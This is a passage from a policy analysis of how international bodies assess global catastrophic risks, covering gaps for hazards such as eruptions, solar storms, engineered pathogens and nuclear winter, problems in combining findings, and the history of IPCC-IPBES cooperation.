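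The planning group costs the UN budget nothing. UNOOSA's *SMPAG* lists the American, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian space agencies among the group's 2025 members. Countries can cooperate more easily on asteroids than on most catastrophic risks because no country causes asteroids or gains from them.

Both groups concentrate on warning and deflection. Rhodes and Kemp point out that an object more than a kilometre across could cool the whole planet, and that preparing for this would fall to the general disaster agencies. Those agencies aren't ready for it. Ravan, De Groeve and colleagues observe in *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* (2022) that the Sendai Framework, the UN's main agreement on disaster risk, does not mention rare, high-impact events. They describe a 2021 exercise in which astronomers gave disaster managers about six months' warning of a fictional impact in central Europe. For much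 of that time, the possible impact area was far too large to evacuate. The exercise involved only a regional disaster in one of the richest parts of the world, and they doubted that other regions would cope as well.

Mineur and colleagues note that there is a 1% trigger for asteroids but nothing comparable for climate tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. They have a point, but the asteroid system would be hard to copy. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact by a method everyone accepts, and a few weeks of observation usually settle whether the asteroid will hit. Experts disagree about the odds that the Atlantic currents will collapse, so governments would argue over whether the threshold had been crossed. The 1% trigger also leads only to a notification and some planning, so it commits governments to very little.

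### Eruptions and solar storms

Rhodes and Kemp estimate that super-eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years, and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand. Yet international arrangements are weaker for volcanoes than for asteroids. The World Organization of Volcano Observatories links 80 observatories in 33 countries, and nine centres warn airlines about ash, but *Supervolcanic eruption* (Sparks, 2022) found that no organisation had a specific mandate for super-eruptions. More than a hundred specialists and officials discussed volcano warnings at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in July 2025. Their summary, *Advancing Volcanic Hazards in Early Warnings for All* (University of Geneva, 2025), notes that volcanic hazards have "no coordinating UN treaty agency". This makes common standards harder to agree than in meteorology, where countries have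 the WMO.

Volcano research isn't concentrated where the danger is greatest either. A volcanologist writing in The Wire notes that there are more published studies of Mount Etna than of all 160 volcanoes in Indonesia, the Philippines and Vanuatu combined. The volcanologist and several colleagues have founded a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, to improve preparedness. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an estimate that monitoring volcanoes worldwide would cost $370 million a year and bring benefits of at least ten times that. The benefit figure is less credible than the cost figure because it depends on how often huge eruptions happen and how much a warning would help when nobody can stop the eruption.

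Better monitoring would also leave much of the gap open. The Geneva meeting was mostly about protecting people who live near volcanoes. Over 800 million people live within 100 kilometres of an active one. Estimating what a magnitude 7 eruption would do to harvests in distant countries takes climate modellers, agronomists and trade economists.

Coverage of severe space weather has a similar gap. Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive electric currents through long power lines. One such storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in 1989. The strongest on record, in 1859, happened before power grids existed. National forecasting centres share warnings through the International Space Environment Service, and the UN's aviation agency has designated centres to alert airlines.

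These services can warn a grid operator that a solar storm is coming, but they don't assess how bad the worst one would be for society, and no international body has that job. Experts disagree sharply about the answer. A report of a US National Academies workshop in 2008 included an estimate that a very large storm could put more than 300 big transformers at risk and leave 130 million Americans without power. Such transformers can take a year or more to replace. In 2012 the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids concluded that the most likely worst case was a voltage collapse, which would cause a blackout but leave most equipment intact. Whether a solar storm belongs on a list of global catastrophic risks depends largely on which assessment is right.

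### Engineered pathogens and solar geoengineering

Many institutions deal with natural outbreaks, but deliberately designed pathogens are less well covered. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system, and Rhodes and Kemp found that its support unit had three staff in 2019. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about 500, as well as a scientific advisory board. The biological convention had very little capacity to review new science. Its member states have since added one post, and in 2023 they began negotiating a scientific advisory mechanism, but they had not agreed on one by the end of 2024.

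The World Health Organization's surveillance should pick up an outbreak whatever its origin, but nobody regularly assesses for governments which dangerous organisms someone could soon build and how much damage they could do. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning, based on an assessment they organised themselves, about "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The Lancet commission of October 2026 considered engineered bioweapons, but *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that it counted them under the malicious use of AI. A weapon built without AI would fit awkwardly under that heading.

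Solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, has had several partial assessments, including the ozone panels' 2022 chapter and passages in the IPCC's general reports. As Rhodes and Kemp explain, no treaty was written for it. A 1976 convention forbids changing the environment for hostile purposes but favours peaceful uses. In 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention made a non-binding decision to hold off on large projects until the science was adequate, but the United States is not a party to that convention.

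The catastrophic scenario for solar geoengineering is that a large programme stops abruptly. If a war or an economic collapse ended one after several decades, much of the warming it had hidden could return within a decade or two. Climate scientists would have to work with people who study wars and state failure to judge that risk. An expert group convened by the UN Environment Programme recommended a fuller scientific review in 2023. The following year Switzerland proposed a UN expert group on the subject, then withdrew the proposal because governments could not agree on the text. Some countries worry that even an assessment would make the technology look respectable, and they would raise the same objection if a cross-hazard panel took up the subject.

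### Extreme climate change

The IPCC already assesses climate change, and its mandate does not prevent it from studying catastrophe, but critics say it gives the subject too little emphasis. Rhodes and Kemp wrote in 2019 that international climate governance concentrates on average outcomes and neglects unlikely but extreme ones. In 2022, *Climate Endgame*, by Luke Kemp and ten colleagues, went further and called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

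They argued that research and IPCC reports paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it was. One reason is that governments chose targets of 1.5°C and 2°C in the Paris Agreement and then asked scientists about those. The paper proposed four lines of research:

- whether climate change could drive mass extinctions
- how it could cause deaths and illness among people on a huge scale
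- how vulnerable societies are to chains of events in which climate damage sets off conflict, political instability or financial crisis
- how to combine these findings with evidence on other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment"

The last of these is close to what a cross-hazard panel would do. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C had prompted a wave of new research, and Kemp and his colleagues hoped a report on catastrophe would do the same.

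Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that climate research already relied too heavily on extreme scenarios, because many studies assumed emissions far higher than now seems plausible. Both complaints can be true. Scientists may have run too many models with implausibly high emissions and still done too little work on how societies would break down under 3°C or 4°C of warming, which moderate emissions could cause if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

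The IPCC has not taken up the proposal. The only special report planned for its seventh assessment cycle is on cities. In early 2025, however, governments agreed on an outline for the main report on physical science that includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. The chapter should improve knowledge of the hazard, but it won't cover famine or conflict, which belong to a different working group. Nobody in the IPCC is assigned to assess how extreme warming would interact with a pandemic or a nuclear war.

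### Food and other shared systems

*Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* describes how a large asteroid impact could threaten the world's food supply in the same way as a nuclear winter or a huge eruption. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* adds that food, water, energy, trade and finance are so tightly linked that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from any explosion.

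Among the UN's food bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) tracks harvests and hunger, the World Food Programme delivers aid, and the intergovernmental Committee on World Food Security has an expert panel that writes reports on request. They mostly deal with hunger caused by poverty, local war or regional drought, when food is available elsewhere. None of them has a standing task of estimating how long the world could feed itself if harvests fell everywhere for several years. The nuclear war panel may produce an estimate for its own scenarios, but volcanologists and asteroid specialists would then have to adapt it or start again.

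Power grids are another shared system. A solar storm, a cyberattack or a war could bring them down, and different specialists study each threat.

| Hazard or system | Who assesses it internationally | Does the work reach the catastrophic end? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | UN panel on its effects, reporting in 2027; UNSCEAR for radiation | Yes for effects; no estimate of likelihood | Mandate stops short, and has no provision for updates |
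| Asteroids | Warning network and mission planning group | Yes for detection and deflection; little on the aftermath | Mandate stops short |
| Very large eruptions | Scientific networks only | Rarely | No body |
| Severe space weather | Forecasting services only | No | No body |
| Engineered pathogens | No standing body; health agencies watch for outbreaks | No | No body |
| Solar geoengineering | Ozone panels and IPCC, in part | Only for some physical effects | No body for the whole question |
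| Extreme climate change | IPCC | Partly; a chapter on abrupt change is planned | Mandate allows it, but the work stops short |
| World food supply | FAO and the food security committee's expert panel | Not for worldwide harvest failure | Shared vulnerability |

### Which gaps could a coordinating layer fill by asking?

A coordinating layer would have no scientists of its own to assess the uncovered hazards. It could ask existing bodies to extend their work, and there are good precedents for this. In 2015 the parties to the climate convention invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of warming, and it published the report three years later. When the General Assembly created the nuclear war panel, it called on ten agencies and programmes, including UNSCEAR, the WMO and FAO, to contribute expertise, data and studies.

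Food supply looks like the best topic for a request. The food security committee already has an expert panel, and one study of a worldwide harvest failure would be useful to everyone who works on eruptions, nuclear war or asteroids. The IPCC could write the special report that Kemp and his colleagues wanted. The asteroid network could describe the aftermath of a kilometre-sized impact in terms that food specialists can use. After 2027, WMO and UNSCEAR could update parts of the nuclear war panel's report, but somebody would still have to combine them.

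The existing bodies would be free to refuse requests from a small secretariat. The IPCC found it hard to turn down the invitation to study 1.5°C of warming because it came from much the same governments that sit in its plenary. A small secretariat would have far less influence. It would also need to offer funding, since a committee as short of staff as UNSCEAR cannot take on another study without it.

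No assessment body covers volcanic eruptions or space weather. Many researchers in each field already work together, so governments could probably close these gaps with a small standing group for each hazard. Each group would need people from outside the field, especially agronomists for eruptions and grid engineers for solar storms. A standalone panel on all hazards could do the same work but would cost much more. Historians, political scientists and forecasters could attempt to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war, but they would have to judge the behaviour of particular governments, and no existing scientific body seems likely to agree to do that.

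The case for new experts is strongest for engineered pathogens. The health agencies know how outbreaks spread but have little to do with weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention has lawyers and diplomats but hardly any scientific staff. Some of the relevant evidence is secret. A thorough public report on which organisms would be most dangerous could also help someone make one, so the experts would need rules on what to leave out. Neither the IPCC nor the ozone panels have had to write such rules.

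## Can findings from separate bodies be combined into one picture of risk?

If governments closed all of these gaps, they would have a report on every catastrophic hazard, but they still could not combine the reports to see which risk was largest. Each body writes for people concerned with one hazard and chooses time periods, measures and terms that suit those readers.

Assessments of different hazards cover different periods and measure harm differently. The IPCC projects mostly to 2100, the asteroid network issues alerts for impacts within 20 years, and volcanologists work with intervals of thousands of years. UNSCEAR estimates cancers, IPBES reports on species and ecosystems, and the Lancet commission counted lost years of healthy life. Adding these harms together would require value judgments, such as how many cancers are as bad as the loss of a fishery.

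Authors also define the same hazard differently. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a globally catastrophic asteroid impact happens once every several hundred thousand years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, estimates that an impact causing global devastation happens once every 10 million years or so. The two figures probably don't conflict, because RAND's is for objects about 3 kilometres across, while Rhodes and Kemp seem to include objects of about 1 kilometre, which are far more common. A reader who saw only the two figures would think the experts disagreed.

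### Different words for uncertainty

The IPCC uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities: "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" no more than 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. Confidence ranges from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The IPCC can therefore have high confidence that something is unlikely.

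IPBES mostly sorts its findings into four categories without probabilities. A finding is "well established" when many studies agree, and "established but incomplete" when only a few studies exist but they agree. It is "unresolved" when several studies reach different conclusions, and "inconclusive" when there is little evidence. UNSCEAR relies mainly on numerical ranges and its distinction between attributed and inferred harm.

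The three bodies would use different terms for the claim that a nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine. IPBES would probably call it unresolved, because research teams disagree about how much soot the fires would produce. Under UNSCEAR's rules, it would be an inference. The IPCC might express high confidence that a given amount of soot would cool the planet, but low confidence in estimates of that amount. All three descriptions would be fair, but there is no formula for converting one into another.

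The IPCC's likelihood scale is also too coarse for very rare events. RAND's figures imply that the chance per century is about 0.67% for a super-eruption and about 0.001% for a 3-kilometre asteroid impact. The scale would label both "exceptionally unlikely", even though the eruption is almost 700 times as likely.

Even technical terms vary in meaning. Many risk analysts use "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from gaps in knowledge, which research can reduce. Willis and colleagues use it for things that cannot be known, such as the true probability of a nuclear war. A panel that borrowed paragraphs from both groups would tell governments that research can reduce an uncertainty and also that the same uncertainty cannot be reduced.

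### Two invented examples

Suppose one panel reports a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophic eruption, and another reports a 5% chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century. The two figures cover different periods, so comparing them directly would wrongly make the pandemic look 50 times as likely. The chance of no catastrophic eruption is 0.999 in one year and 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905, over 100 years. That leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophic eruption in the century, nearly twice the figure for the pandemic.

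This conversion assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is reasonable for volcanoes but a poor assumption for nuclear war, where a change of leaders or a crisis can alter the risk within weeks. Willis and colleagues report that eruptions one step below a super-eruption happen once or twice every 1,000 years, which converts to a 9.5% to 18% chance per century. The one-in-six chance that Stauffer and colleagues give for eruptions of about this size is within that range.

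For the second example, suppose that a panel on AI and a panel on biological threats each report a 5% risk of catastrophe this century. Both totals include the same pathway, in which someone uses AI to design a pandemic virus, and both put it at one percentage point. Adding the totals gives 10%, which counts that pathway twice. The correct total is 9%: four points that only the AI panel counts, four that only the biological panel counts, and one that they share. (It would be slightly lower if more than one of the catastrophes could happen in the same century.)

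An error of one point may not matter much. But if the shared pathway accounted for four of the five points, the true total would be 6%, far below the sum of 10%. Readers could find the mistake only if both panels broke their totals down by pathway. The panels could also make the opposite mistake and both omit the AI-designed virus, each leaving it to the other.

### A sudden loss of sunlight

*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* treats the loss of sunlight after a nuclear war, a very large eruption or an asteroid impact as a single class of disaster. This class is a good test of whether separate bodies could combine their findings, because the three disasters begin differently but then follow largely the same course.

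**Particles reach the upper atmosphere.** In a nuclear war, these would mostly be soot from burning cities. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the science requested by the US Congress, traces the effects from the first explosions through to society, excluding radioactive fallout. Heat from the explosions would start fires, and blast damage would start more. Where there was enough fuel, the fires could merge into a firestorm with a strong column of rising air. Rain and other processes would remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reached the stratosphere, above the weather, could stay for years.

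Much therefore depends on how much fuel a city contains, how much of it burns and how high the smoke rises. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, describes the dispute: one group of modellers expects enough soot for a worldwide famine, while Reisner and colleagues predict that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Reisner's team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, based its 2018 simulation on a suburban part of Atlanta. Critics replied that an area with so much open space holds too little fuel to represent a dense Indian or Pakistani city. The National Academies found that experts know much less about the fuel in cities than in forests, and *COMBUST* (2025) has since mapped the combustible mass of the built environment across the contiguous United States. Similar maps of the cities in the India-Pakistan scenarios could narrow the disagreement.

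The particles from an eruption would mostly be sulphate droplets, which form from sulphur dioxide. The cooling depends on the amount of sulphur and the volcano's latitude, so the volume of rock erupted is a poor guide to it. Droplet size also matters, because large droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner. Estimates of how much a super-eruption would cool the planet have ranged from about 2°C to 8°C, but in 2024 Zachary McGraw and colleagues calculated that the cooling would probably be no more than 1.5°C. If they are right, super-eruptions are much less dangerous than most lists of catastrophic risks suggest.

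An asteroid impact would throw up dust and could start large fires. In 2025 Lan Dai and Axel Timmermann simulated the impact of an object about 500 metres across, and in their worst case the planet cooled by about 4°C. RAND's table lists objects of about 300 metres as devastating to a country and objects of about 3 kilometres as devastating to the globe. For the wide range of sizes in between, climate effects could determine how severe the impact is.

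**The surface cools and rainfall changes.** From this point the source of the particles matters less, although soot tends to last longer than sulphate or dust because it absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. In a 2007 simulation by Alan Robock and colleagues, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the planet by 7 to 8°C for several years, and it was still 4°C colder than normal after a decade. Rainfall fell by almost half. The National Academies consider climate models robust compared with the rest of the chain, but found that different models had been tested too little against each other and that research on the oceans relied on a single model.

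A nuclear war would thin the ozone layer, because soot heats the stratosphere and nitrogen oxides from the explosions react with ozone. Smoke would at first block much of the extra ultraviolet light, but more would reach the ground as the smoke cleared. Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated this in 2021 and found a peak ozone loss of about 75% for a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot, and 25% for one that produced 5 million. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses such simulations to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. That estimate isn't directly comparable with a worldwide estimate of famine deaths, because it covers three countries and a disease that takes years to develop.

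Harvests would fail because crops would suffer from cold, darkness and lack of rain at once. Agricultural scientists have studied warming far more than cooling, and the National Academies warn that researchers can't predict the effects of cooling by reversing the results of warming studies, because warming is gradual and gives farmers and ecosystems time to adapt. The sea could replace only some of the lost food, since the light available to marine plants could fall by half in the worst cases.

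*Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) combines models of crops and fisheries with estimates for livestock in six nuclear war scenarios, which produce between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. It estimates that more than 2 billion people could starve after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The smallest scenario, also a war between India and Pakistan, leads to 255 million famine deaths, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*. Estimates for "a regional nuclear war" can therefore differ by a factor of about eight.

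These numbers are based on assumptions about what people would do, not forecasts of it. The 255 million figure, for example, is based on the assumptions that international trade stops and that every survivor gets just enough to eat. The famine would be worse if people hoarded food or distributed it badly, and milder if countries kept trading or found new sources of food. Xia and colleagues found that measures such as wasting less food would help only a little. Researchers at ALLFED, an organisation that works on food supply after global disasters, are more hopeful about "resilient foods", which people could still produce after conventional harvests failed. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* sets out their case but calls for pilot-scale trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions, which suggests that the evidence is still limited. It also isn't clear that industry and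 trade would work well enough after a large war to produce such foods.

The scenarios also differ in size, which is another reason for caution. The largest war in the famine study involves 4,400 weapons. The largest of the four scenarios that the National Academies propose for future research involves 2,000, because it assumes that each side would use about half its stockpile. Combining the number of weapons from one study with the number of deaths from the other would describe a war that neither examined.

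The table below matches each step with the international body that has the closest mandate. IPBES could add the effects on wildlife, and UNSCEAR could add the effects of fallout.

| Step | Closest international body | Figures that the next step needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles reach the stratosphere | Nuclear war effects panel for soot, until 2027; volcano research networks for sulphate; no body for asteroid dust | Mass, height and size of the particles | Little data on urban fuel; disputed droplet sizes |
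| Cooling and loss of rainfall | IPCC, with the World Meteorological Organization | Temperature, light and rain by region and season | Few comparisons between models |
| Ozone loss | Ozone panels | Ultraviolet light at the surface | Ozone studies leave out organic particles in smoke |
| Crop and fishery losses | Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Food produced in each region | Little research on sudden cooling |
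| Famine | Expert panel of the Committee on World Food Security | Number of people short of food, and for how long | Nobody knows how governments and traders would react |

The bodies in the table could cover most of the chain between them, but only if each could use the previous one's results. Uncertainty also grows at every step. If three steps could each be wrong by a factor of two, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of eight. To handle this, the National Academies suggest that each group of modellers work out the lower and upper limits of its results, and that the next group use a set of cases spanning that range. Food specialists could then estimate the harvest for 5, 50 or 150 million tonnes of soot without waiting for fire scientists to agree on the amount. To reuse those estimates for eruptions and asteroids, they would have to adjust for how long the particles last and how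 they change the light.

### Do interactions matter more than single hazards?

Some researchers believe that assessing hazards one at a time misses most of the danger. Sundaram and Mani describe a shift in the field from studying simple chains, such as war leading to firestorms, soot and famine, to treating catastrophe as a property of complex, highly connected systems. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed classifying catastrophic risks by the critical system they threaten, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the reasons people fail to prevent or limit it. For example, a pathogen and a computer virus are unrelated hazards that spread in similar ways, since both copy themselves and travel along networks that people built.

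The argument for assessing hazards together is that the same features of the modern world would make almost any disaster worse. Trade protects people against small shocks, because a country with a bad harvest can buy food elsewhere. In a large shock, exporting countries may ban exports to protect their own people, which raises prices and encourages others to do the same. The world also relies on a few staple grains from a few large exporters, and on fertiliser and machinery that need working factories. Some dangers appear only when something else goes wrong. Climate change, for instance, could leave societies less able to recover from a war or a pandemic. On this view, a panel that assessed every hazard perfectly but separately would still underestimate the total risk.

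The main objection is that nobody can estimate these interactions well enough to rank them. Stauffer's team selected ten hazards, which form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most of these combinations have no historical example. An estimate would need the chance of each hazard, its effect on the others and the reactions of governments, and small changes in any of these could change the answer completely. People who favour the systemic approach mostly accept this, saying that in such a complex system experts may not know all the possible outcomes, let alone how likely each one is.

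The objection is convincing against ranking the interactions between hazards, but it doesn't show that a panel should ignore them. A government can find a weakness that several hazards share without knowing how likely each hazard is. Larger food stocks would help after a nuclear war, an eruption or an asteroid impact, so their value depends on the combined chance of all three, and specialists in any one hazard would tend to underestimate it. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) proposed combining the separate lines of research in a single assessment to inform practical decisions of this sort. The systemic argument is weakest when it stops at the general claim that everything is connected, which a finance ministry can't act on. An estimate of how many months of food the world has in storage would be a more useful starting point.

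### What happened when one team assessed six hazards

The RAND study is a useful test of how far a single team can get. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. They turned to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. The team searched databases of published research and summarised what it found on six hazards, using only unclassified material.

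Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each hazard: what could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how the risk might change over the next decade, what anyone could do about it and how good the evidence was. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event might kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt. They grouped deaths into broad bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".

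| Hazard | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No number | Rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | A 3-kilometre object about every 10 million years | Steady or falling | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Robust for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
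| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemics | No number | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Super-eruptions | About one every 15,000 years | Steady or falling | Clear that they happen, uncertain about global effects |

The team gave two reasons for not centring the study on probabilities. The evidence for several hazards was so sparse that the team would have had low confidence in any estimate, even one from a structured survey of experts. The hazards also arise in very different ways, from geological processes to political decisions, and the team thought that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". It described the steps by which each catastrophe could unfold and marked which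 ones scientists understood well. It also charted the hazards by the quality of the evidence and how much of the world they would affect. The team recommends making plans where the evidence is adequate and doing more research where it is poor.

That was a reasonable choice for nuclear war and AI. Estimates that range from negligible to over 80% don't help anyone rank nuclear war against other hazards, and averaging them would only hide the disagreement. But the team could have gone further with the natural hazards, whose frequencies it did report. Super-eruptions are much more frequent than impacts by 3-kilometre asteroids, even if the estimates for both are off by a factor of ten. A ranking that left out the uncertain cases would be more useful to a government than no ranking.

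The study was weakest on interactions between hazards. Willis and colleagues name these as one of four factors that drive changes in risk, but they limited the individual assessments mainly to direct effects. They also reported low confidence in current understanding of how a catastrophe could lead to the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Interactions may have received less attention partly because one to three researchers covered each hazard, while a separate group dealt with common themes. Putting experts in one organisation made their reports much easier to compare, but it didn't by itself produce a study of how the hazards combine. A new international panel would need to assign that work from the start.

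### Minimum common standards

A cross-hazard panel of any design would need the experts who supply its findings to follow a few shared rules:

1. Give each probability for a stated period, preferably both per year and per century, and say whether the yearly risk is likely to stay the same.
2. Report deaths in the same broad bands, with a time limit for counting them. Report other kinds of harm separately instead of converting everything into one score.
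3. Use shared scenarios wherever one group's results feed into another's, and pass on the full range of results as well as the best estimate.
4. Break each total down by pathway and agree which body counts the pathways that two hazards share.
5. State likelihood separately from confidence, using numbers for events with a chance below 1%.
6. Mark which findings rest on observed cases and which are inferred, as UNSCEAR does, and give the date of the underlying evidence.
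7. Allow experts to give no number, provided they explain why and say what evidence would change their minds. Rank two risks only when their ranges don't overlap, or barely do.

Existing bodies could keep their own terms in their reports and add a short annex that follows these rules. They would have to agree to this before their authors began work, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the pathways behind a total years later. If the IPCC missed the start of one cycle, it might have to wait most of a decade for the next.

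## What happened when assessment bodies worked together?

Rules like these would require separate bodies to plan their work together, which they have seldom done. The two best-documented attempts involve the IPCC, which published a report with the Montreal Protocol's technology panel in 2005 and held a workshop with IPBES in 2020.

### How the IPCC and IPBES settled on a workshop

Climate change threatens many species, but IPBES's first global assessment found in 2019 that climate measures which take up a lot of land could also be a major threat to plants and animals. It found too that protecting forests and soils could slow warming. That May, the IPBES plenary ordered a technical paper on the subject and told its secretariat to find out whether the IPCC would help write it. The paper was meant for the next big meetings of the biodiversity and climate treaties, the first of which was due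 in October 2020.

IPBES's *Work on biodiversity and climate change* (2021) records how this plan shrank. Some governments raised the request when the IPCC met in Kyoto a few days later, but the IPCC made no decision. The subject came up again in Geneva in August, under "any other business". The IPCC's deputy secretary said there was plenty of interest in working together, but that the timetable made it extremely challenging because the IPCC was in the middle of its sixth round of assessments. The IPCC's next chance to approve a joint paper was in February 2020, which would have left about eight months to choose authors, write the text and have it reviewed.

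A workshop emerged from informal talks as a compromise. IPBES's bureau considered writing the paper alone and holding the workshop as well, but decided that the two would duplicate each other. The IPCC's bureau agreed to the workshop in principle in October 2019. Neither plenary had to authorise it, which made it much easier to arrange than the other options that the IPBES secretariat later set out:

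| Form of cooperation | Who must agree to it | Who approves the text | Minimum time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment | Both plenaries, in a series of matching decisions | Both plenaries | Five years | A three-year assessment, plus three extra or extended plenary sessions |
| Joint technical paper | Both plenaries | Its authors, with an editorial board from both bodies | Three years | Three expert meetings |
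| Co-sponsored workshop | IPBES's bureau and expert panel, and the relevant IPCC body | The workshop's steering committee | One year | One expert meeting |
| Liaison group | Both plenaries | Not applicable | One year | Depends on how often it meets |

According to IPBES (2021), the IPCC and IPBES worked together for the first time on a meeting of about 50 experts, half from each community. Each body chose six of the steering committee's 12 members and supplied one of its two chairs, Hans-Otto Pörtner for the IPCC and Robert Scholes for IPBES. The committee picked the experts, and found the IPBES half by searching the platform's list of experts for people who had declared knowledge of both climate change and biodiversity. Britain was to host the meeting in May 2020, with extra support from Norway, but the committee postponed it because of COVID-19. The experts met online for four days that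 December.

### What the workshop found

The results came out on 10 June 2021 in two parts. *IPBES-IPCC co-sponsored workshop report synopsis on biodiversity and climate change*, by Pörtner, Scholes and colleagues, gives the main conclusions. The longer *Scientific outcome of the IPBES-IPCC co-sponsored workshop on biodiversity and climate change* sets out the evidence for them.

The experts found that protecting or restoring places rich in both carbon and species, such as peatlands, mangroves and old forests, helps both the climate and biodiversity. They estimated that reducing deforestation and forest damage could avoid emissions of 0.4 to 5.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Other climate measures harm biodiversity. Growing energy crops as monocultures over very large areas destroys habitat, as does planting trees on natural grassland. Some forms of renewable energy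 take up a lot of land or increase mining.

The most useful finding was that measures to protect biodiversity usually help the climate too, or at least do it little damage, while measures that aim only at the climate often hurt biodiversity. A government can see from this that its climate ministry has more need to check its plans with its biodiversity ministry than the reverse. The experts reached this conclusion without converting species and tonnes of carbon into a common unit, because they needed to know only whether each measure's side effects were good or bad. A cross-hazard panel could sort precautions in the same way. For example, research on dangerous viruses may help with vaccines but adds to the risk of a laboratory accident.

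The workshop report has a much weaker formal status than an ordinary IPCC or IPBES assessment. According to its disclaimer, co-sponsorship does not mean that either body endorses or approves the conclusions, and neither put the text through its own review. Outside experts peer-reviewed it, but governments did not comment on a draft or approve a summary. The IPBES plenary received the proceedings as an information document. A government that disliked the passage on energy crops could therefore truthfully say that it had never agreed to that passage.

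One conclusion did win government approval by another route. The workshop report cited estimates that 30% to 50% of the world's land and sea needs effective protection. In February 2022 governments approved, line by line, an IPCC summary that gave the same range. Pörtner and Debra Roberts, who had both sat on the workshop's steering committee, co-chaired the working group that produced it. The IPCC's authors had assessed the research themselves, so the workshop may have made little difference, but the case does show how shared experts can carry a finding from an informal report into an official one. In December 2022 the parties to the biodiversity convention adopted a target of protecting 30% by 2030, a figure that had been in their drafts since January 2020, before the workshop met.

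### What followed, up to 2026

IPBES's bureau had intended the workshop to feed into its next large project, an assessment of the links between biodiversity, water, food and health. The plenary session that approved the outline of this "nexus" assessment opened four days after the workshop report came out, so most governments would have had little time to study the report first. Some of the workshop's influence probably came through participants such as Pamela McElwee, who later co-chaired the nexus assessment.

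The nexus assessment took 165 experts about three years and treated climate change as a fifth element alongside the original four. It found that scenarios which put food production first could improve nutrition but damaged biodiversity, water and the climate, and that focusing only on climate change could harm biodiversity and food. The work was done within one organisation, and only one plenary had to approve the summary. Even so, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that participants considered the December 2024 session in Windhoek unprecedentedly challenging, particularly the negotiations over the nexus assessment. Widening one body's subject avoids the need for approval from two plenaries, but it gives that body's governments more to disagree about.

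At the same session, governments made a cautious decision on working with the IPCC. The IPCC's *Matters Related to UNFCCC and Other International Bodies* (2026), a note that the IPBES secretariat prepared for the IPCC's March 2026 meeting, reports that governments invited IPBES's officers and experts to exchange information with the IPCC within each body's existing rules, and stressed that any such activity must be transparent. They also asked for a list of voluntary collaborations already under way. The wording on rules and transparency suggests that some governments did not want scientists arranging joint work between sessions.

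The decision's main practical result is a second workshop on biodiversity and climate change, which IPBES planned for the second half of 2026 in Geneva. It is meant to support IPBES's second global assessment, due in 2028. Switzerland offered to host the workshop and pay for eligible participants' travel. IPBES invited the IPCC to suggest experts and to consider co-sponsoring the event, but the March note does not record an acceptance.

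IPBES's midterm review, which its member governments welcomed in February 2026, recommends more opportunities to collaborate with UN partners, environmental treaties and other scientific bodies to align programmes and share information and tools. In late 2027, the IPBES plenary will consider a costed plan for carrying out the recommendations. If IPBES and the IPCC began a joint assessment that year, the secretariat's five-year minimum would put the report in 2032 at the earliest.

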